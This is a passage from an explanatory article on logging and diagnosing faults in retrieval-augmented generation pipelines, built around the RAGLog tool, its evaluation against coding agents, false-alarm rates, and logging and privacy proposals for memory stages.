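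With only the default fields, a trace of the contractor's question would therefore contain model names, timings and token counts. The field for errors such as timeouts would be empty because every call succeeded.

OpenInference, a set of conventions from the company Arize, has separate span types for retrievers, embedding calls, rerankers and evaluators. A reranker span can hold the documents and their scores before and after reranking, so a developer could see the exception drop from second place to fourth. Arize converts OpenTelemetry's fields into its own when they arrive, so developers don't have to commit permanently to either convention.

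Neither convention lists a span type for query rewriting or summarising. A rewrite by a language model appears as an ordinary model call, with the same label as the call that writes the answer.

| Stage | What a trace can hold | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | An ordinary model call, with its text if turned on | Whether the query kept every condition |
| Retriever | The query, document identifiers and scores | Whether the results contain the evidence |
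| Reranker | In OpenInference, the documents and scores before and after | Whether the cut-off removed any evidence |
| Generator | Model, settings, token counts and, if turned on, the messages | Whether the answer uses the context correctly |

According to Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry added an event for evaluations in version 1.38 and a span for retrieval in version 1.40. The event gives scores a standard place in the trace, but a person or a separate program still has to produce them.

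### From logged calls to a verdict

Naveed and colleagues built their dataset to train and test such a program, RAGLog, which needs no reference answers. RAGLog uses the same proxy that injected the faults, but in normal operation the proxy forwards each call unchanged and keeps a copy.

RAGLog first works out which stage made each call. Its rules use the web address, the model name and the format of the request. Rewriters and generators often use the same chat service, so the rules also use the call's position and content. If no rule fits, RAGLog prompts Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model, with a yes-or-no question about each stage in turn. The rules alone correctly classified all 80,778 calls from the five pipelines and 149 of 158 calls to unfamiliar services. With the model as a fallback, RAGLog correctly classified 156 of those 158.

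RAGLog then copies the text into a common schema with fields for the inputs and outputs of each of the five stages. For each pipeline, it identifies once which field of each provider's format holds the query, the chunks or the ranking, then reuses that mapping. If a pipeline searches internally, RAGLog reconstructs the retrieved list from the reranker's input.

The run then goes through three kinds of check. Simple rules compare the names, numbers and dates in the question with those in the rewrite, count lost words and look for an added "not". The rules would count "contractor" as a lost word, even though it is neither a name nor a number. A small embedding model measures how much the rewrite differs from the question, and whether the reranked order agrees with the chunks' similarity to the question. Claude Haiku 5.5 receives five separate prompts about the run. In response to most of them,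 it gives its confidence, from 0 to 100, that a specific fault is present, such as a rewrite that drops a constraint.

No single check decides the verdict. For each stage *s*, RAGLog trains three statistical models on labelled runs and takes a weighted average of their estimates that the stage is faulty:

$$p_s(x)=\tfrac{1}{3}\,p_s^{\text{LR}}(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_s^{\text{GB}}(x)+\tfrac{1}{6}\,p_s^{\text{ET}}(x).$$

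LR is a logistic regression, and GB and ET are two models built from many decision trees. If their estimated probabilities of a reranker fault are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.50, the weighted average is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.68. RAGLog flags the stage if the average reaches a threshold chosen during training. The input *x* contains the measurements from every stage, because a weak list of search results may be caused by the query rewrite before it.

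### Following the evidence without a reference answer

One of the five prompts, the evidence-flow check, comes close to measuring evidence survival in live use. The language model lists the pieces of information needed to answer the question. For each piece, the model decides whether it appears in the chunks passed to the generator, whether it appears only in the excluded chunks, and how the answer uses it, if at all.

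| Where the piece of information is | Stage under suspicion |
|---|---|
| In none of the retrieved chunks | Retriever |
| Only in chunks below the cut-off | Reranker |
| In the generator's context, but missing or wrong in the answer | Generator |

For the contractor's question, the model might list the length of leave for staff hired in 2025 and whether contractors qualify. The context contains the length of leave, but if the rule on contractors appears only in a chunk below the cut-off, the check points to the reranker. RAGLog then clears any flag on the retriever, because the retriever found the chunk.

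The check is much less reliable when the search never finds the exception. Some models might still list whether contractors qualify as a fact they need, but a model that lists only the length of leave would find it in the context and report that nothing is missing.

Naveed and colleagues tested how much each part contributes by removing it and retraining the rest. Without any language-model checks, RAGLog's main score on ordinary runs, explained below, fell from 0.73 to 0.45. Removing only the evidence-flow check lowered the score by 0.027 on ordinary runs and 0.025 on runs with injected faults. These drops are small, but no other single check made a statistically significant difference on both kinds of run.

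Other tools that work without reference answers cover less of the pipeline. Naveed and colleagues describe three of them. MetaRAG splits an answer into facts, rewrites these with synonyms and antonyms, and compares the results with the context, so it tests only the generator. RAG-Critic separates retrieval errors from generation errors, but only in answers that it classifies as wrong. Doctor-RAG finds the earliest failing step of an agent's run, but only if someone already knows that the run failed.

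### Results on ordinary runs

For comparison, Naveed and colleagues gave the same logs to two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both received definitions of the stages and faults and wrote their own scripts to analyse the logs. Claude Code used the same model as RAGLog's checks, while Codex used the stronger GPT-5.5.

The scores are for whole stages, so F1 here has nothing to do with the wording of an answer. Precision *P* is the share of flagged stages that were faulty, recall *R* is the share of faulty stages that the system flagged, and

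$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The pooled score counts the decisions about all stages together. These are the results for the 1,500 natural runs.

| | RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled precision | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pooled recall | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Pooled F1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| F1, rewriter | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| F1, retriever | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| F1, reranker | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
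| F1, generator | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Fault-free runs flagged | 13.6% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Cost per run, in US cents | 0.49 | 1.08 | 3.65 |

RAGLog does better because it finds more faults, though it also raises more false alarms. It did particularly well on the 202 runs where the answer was correct despite a fault, naming at least one faulty stage in 144 of them, compared with 59 for Claude Code and 32 for Codex. Claude Code and Codex may have relied on a visibly bad answer as a sign that something was wrong.

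The rewriter was still the hardest of the four stages in the table. RAGLog caught 76% of faulty rewrites, but its precision was 0.42, so more than half of its flags were counted as false. Some of those flags may have been right and the labels wrong, since the judges who made the labels often disagreed about the rewriter.

RAGLog had an advantage over the agents because its statistical models were trained on 1,000 development runs of the same five pipelines, labelled by the same judges. The models could therefore learn what those judges tended to call a fault. When Naveed and colleagues left each pipeline out of the training in turn, the pooled F1 on the unseen pipeline averaged 0.67. That is a better estimate of how the tool would perform on a new system, although the questions still came from the same three public collections.

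On runs with injected faults, the three systems scored almost the same: 0.84 for RAGLog, 0.82 for Codex and 0.80 for Claude Code. Injected faults seem to be much easier to detect than natural ones, since Codex caught 82% of the faulty rewrites in the injected runs but only 2% in the natural runs. Anyone who compares a query with the original question can easily spot a wrong year, but not a slight narrowing of the query. Testing a detector only on injected faults could therefore greatly overstate how well it would work in use.

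RAGLog's structured logs may also be useful without its checks. In a trial on five sets of runs, when Claude Code received the schema instead of the raw logs, its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and its cost per question fell from 0.70 to 0.22 cents. Codex's cost also fell, but its F1 dropped from 0.77 to 0.75.

### Ten thousand runs

A false-positive rate of 13.6% sounds tolerable, and whether it is depends on how many runs are faulty to begin with. If π is the share of faulty runs, *R* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* its false-positive rate, then

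$$\text{share of alerts that are real}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}.$$

RAGLog flagged 84% of the faulty runs in the study, including runs where it flagged the wrong stage. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 runs, first with the study's share of faulty runs and then with an illustrative share of 2%.

| | 36.7% of runs faulty | 2% of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 3,673 | 200 |
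| Real alerts | 3,085 | 168 |
| Missed faults | 588 | 32 |
| False alerts | 860 | 1,333 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 78% | 11% |

In the second case, a developer would open about nine alerts to find one fault. The agents would do little better. 17% of Claude Code's alerts and 19% of Codex's would be real, and the agents would miss about half of the faults. Running RAGLog on all 10,000 runs would cost about $49. Checking the 1,501 alerts at two minutes each would take a person 50 hours, so the checking would cost more than the model.

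Monitoring more stages of a run makes false alarms more common unless each check becomes more accurate, because one false flag is enough to trigger an alert. RAGLog wrongly flags 4.6% of healthy stages, and the study's runs had four stages on average. If false flags were independent, 1 − 0.954⁴, or about 17%, of fault-free runs would trigger an alert, which is close to the measured 13.6%. Adding a compressor, a compaction step and a memory store, each with the same false-flag rate, would raise the 17% to about 28%.

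Developers can raise the alert threshold for any stage, which reduces false alarms but misses more faults. They can also track how often alerts occur across many runs. If the share of runs with a reranker flag doubles after a software update, the update is worth investigating even if most individual flags are wrong.

RAGLog takes about five seconds per run. Because it works after the pipeline has replied, it doesn't slow the chatbot down, but the contractor has already read "sixteen weeks" when the alert arrives. Slipstream's check, by contrast, can repair a summary before the agent uses it.

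### When language models check language models

The scores above measure agreement with the OpenAI and Anthropic language models that labelled the test runs. These judges had more information than RAGLog, so they weren't simply repeating its task. But if the judges and RAGLog's own model all misclassify a certain kind of rewrite as harmless, the scores will count that error as a correct result.

Models from the same company might also agree with one another for reasons unrelated to accuracy. RAGLog scored 0.73 with Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.69 with GPT-5 Mini and 0.67 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini was the only one of the three from a company that supplied no judge, which might explain its lower score, but it may just be a weaker model. Agreement between models from the same company can't explain all of RAGLog's lead over the agents, because Claude Code used the same Claude model and scored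 0.58.

A check can also share a weakness with the stage it checks. When a pipeline retrieves many chunks, a small cross-encoder selects which of those below the cut-off the evidence-flow check will examine, picking the ones that seem most relevant to the question. If the pipeline's reranker scored the exception low because of its wording, the cross-encoder may do so too, since it is the same type of model, and the check would then never examine the exception.

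Repeating the check does not protect against this, because a systematic mistake would recur each time. Naveed and colleagues ran RAGLog's language-model checks three times on 150 runs, and 95% to 97% of the verdicts stayed the same. Combining different kinds of checks is more useful, since a rule that counts lost words has different weaknesses from a model that judges meaning. A developer could also have people review a random sample of runs, including some that triggered no alert, to estimate the number of faults that every automatic check misses.

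RAGLog's schema doesn't include compressors, compaction or memory stores, and it doesn't support agents that choose and repeat their own searches. If a pipeline had a compressor, RAGLog might discard its calls as irrelevant. If the compressor then removed the exception, the exception would be in the retrieved chunks but not in the generator's context. A reranker fault produces the same pattern, so the alert could send the developer to the wrong component.

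### What to log for summaries and memory

Tracing conventions have begun to cover memory. Latitude, a tracing service, lists OpenTelemetry operations for creating, updating, deleting and searching memory records. But an operation's name doesn't always show what the system chose to do. A package that the developer nagkumar91 proposed for tracing Mem0 labels both adding and changing a memory "update_memory", and labels both searching memories and requesting all of them "search_memory".

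The fields in the next table are a proposal, based on the faults that experiments have found in these stages. They are not a published standard.

| Stage | What to record | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor | The full passages, the shortened text, the items dropped, and a link from each new sentence to its source | The summary keeps the rule and drops the exception |
| Compaction | The history before, the summary after, and a list of the user's rules and personal facts with a mark for each that survived | "Don't email HR until I've seen the draft" disappears |
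| Memory writing | The message behind each entry, and the facts considered but not saved | The system never saves the user's status as a contractor |
| Memory updating | The old entry, the new entry and the reason for the change | A former job remains the current one |
| Memory recall | The search, the chosen entries, and those considered but not recalled, with their scores | The peanut allergy comes third when there is room for two |

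The evidence-flow check could treat these stages like a reranker if it had the text from before and after each step. It would test whether a piece of information in the input is missing from the output.

The list of dropped items is easy to produce if the compressor only selects sentences. If it writes new text, a language model has to judge whether that text still conveys what each original sentence said, and the list depends on that judgement. The list of facts not saved is also limited, because it can show that the system identified the user's status and rejected it, but not that the system never identified it. Only a search of the original conversation would reveal that omission.

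For recall, logging every entry in a large store would produce mostly noise. Logging the chosen entries and the next twenty or so would catch narrow misses but not an entry that ranked far below the cut-off, so a developer could occasionally log the complete ranking for a sample of questions. The memory system in *D²ACCI* already logs the entries it filters out or drops, which suggests this kind of logging is practical.

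### Privacy and storage

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the fields that a fault check needs. It warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that search queries may contain sensitive information. An older version of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that records prompts to let developers turn that recording off, and gave privacy as the first reason. TrueFoundry, a vendor, adds that the conventions can only describe how to record such content, and that the organisation decides whether to keep, export or redact it.

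Redaction can disable RAGLog's checks, because its rules can't compare the names, numbers and dates in a question with those in its rewrite if another program has blacked them all out. Replacing each one with a consistent code would preserve the comparison. If "Hangzhou" became "PLACE_1" wherever it occurred, a rewrite with "PLACE_2" would still be visibly wrong. Truncating long messages is worse, because it could remove the exception that the check is meant to detect.

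Checking also sends user data to more places. RAGLog sends the question, the chunks and the answer to the company that runs its language model, and the pipeline may not already use that company. A log of memory entries considered but not recalled would copy a user's allergy into the record of every question about dinner, even though the generator never received it. Storing an identifier instead of the text would avoid this. If the user later deleted the entry, the identifier would no longer retrieve the text, as the user presumably wanted, but the developer could no longer investigate the old answer.

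Storing the records is cheap. At about four characters per token, a 100,000-token history takes up 400 kilobytes, and 10,000 of them take up about 4 gigabytes. Reading the records costs more. The six chunks that each generator received in the study totalled about 3,000 tokens, while RAGLog's checks used 22,000 to 40,000 input tokens per question, depending on the model. Leaving out the most expensive check cuts the cost by about 20% with little loss of accuracy. RAGLog can also run in batches or stop at a spending limit. A developer could keep the full text for a few weeks and only the verdicts after that, as long as someone reviews the alerts before the text is deleted.
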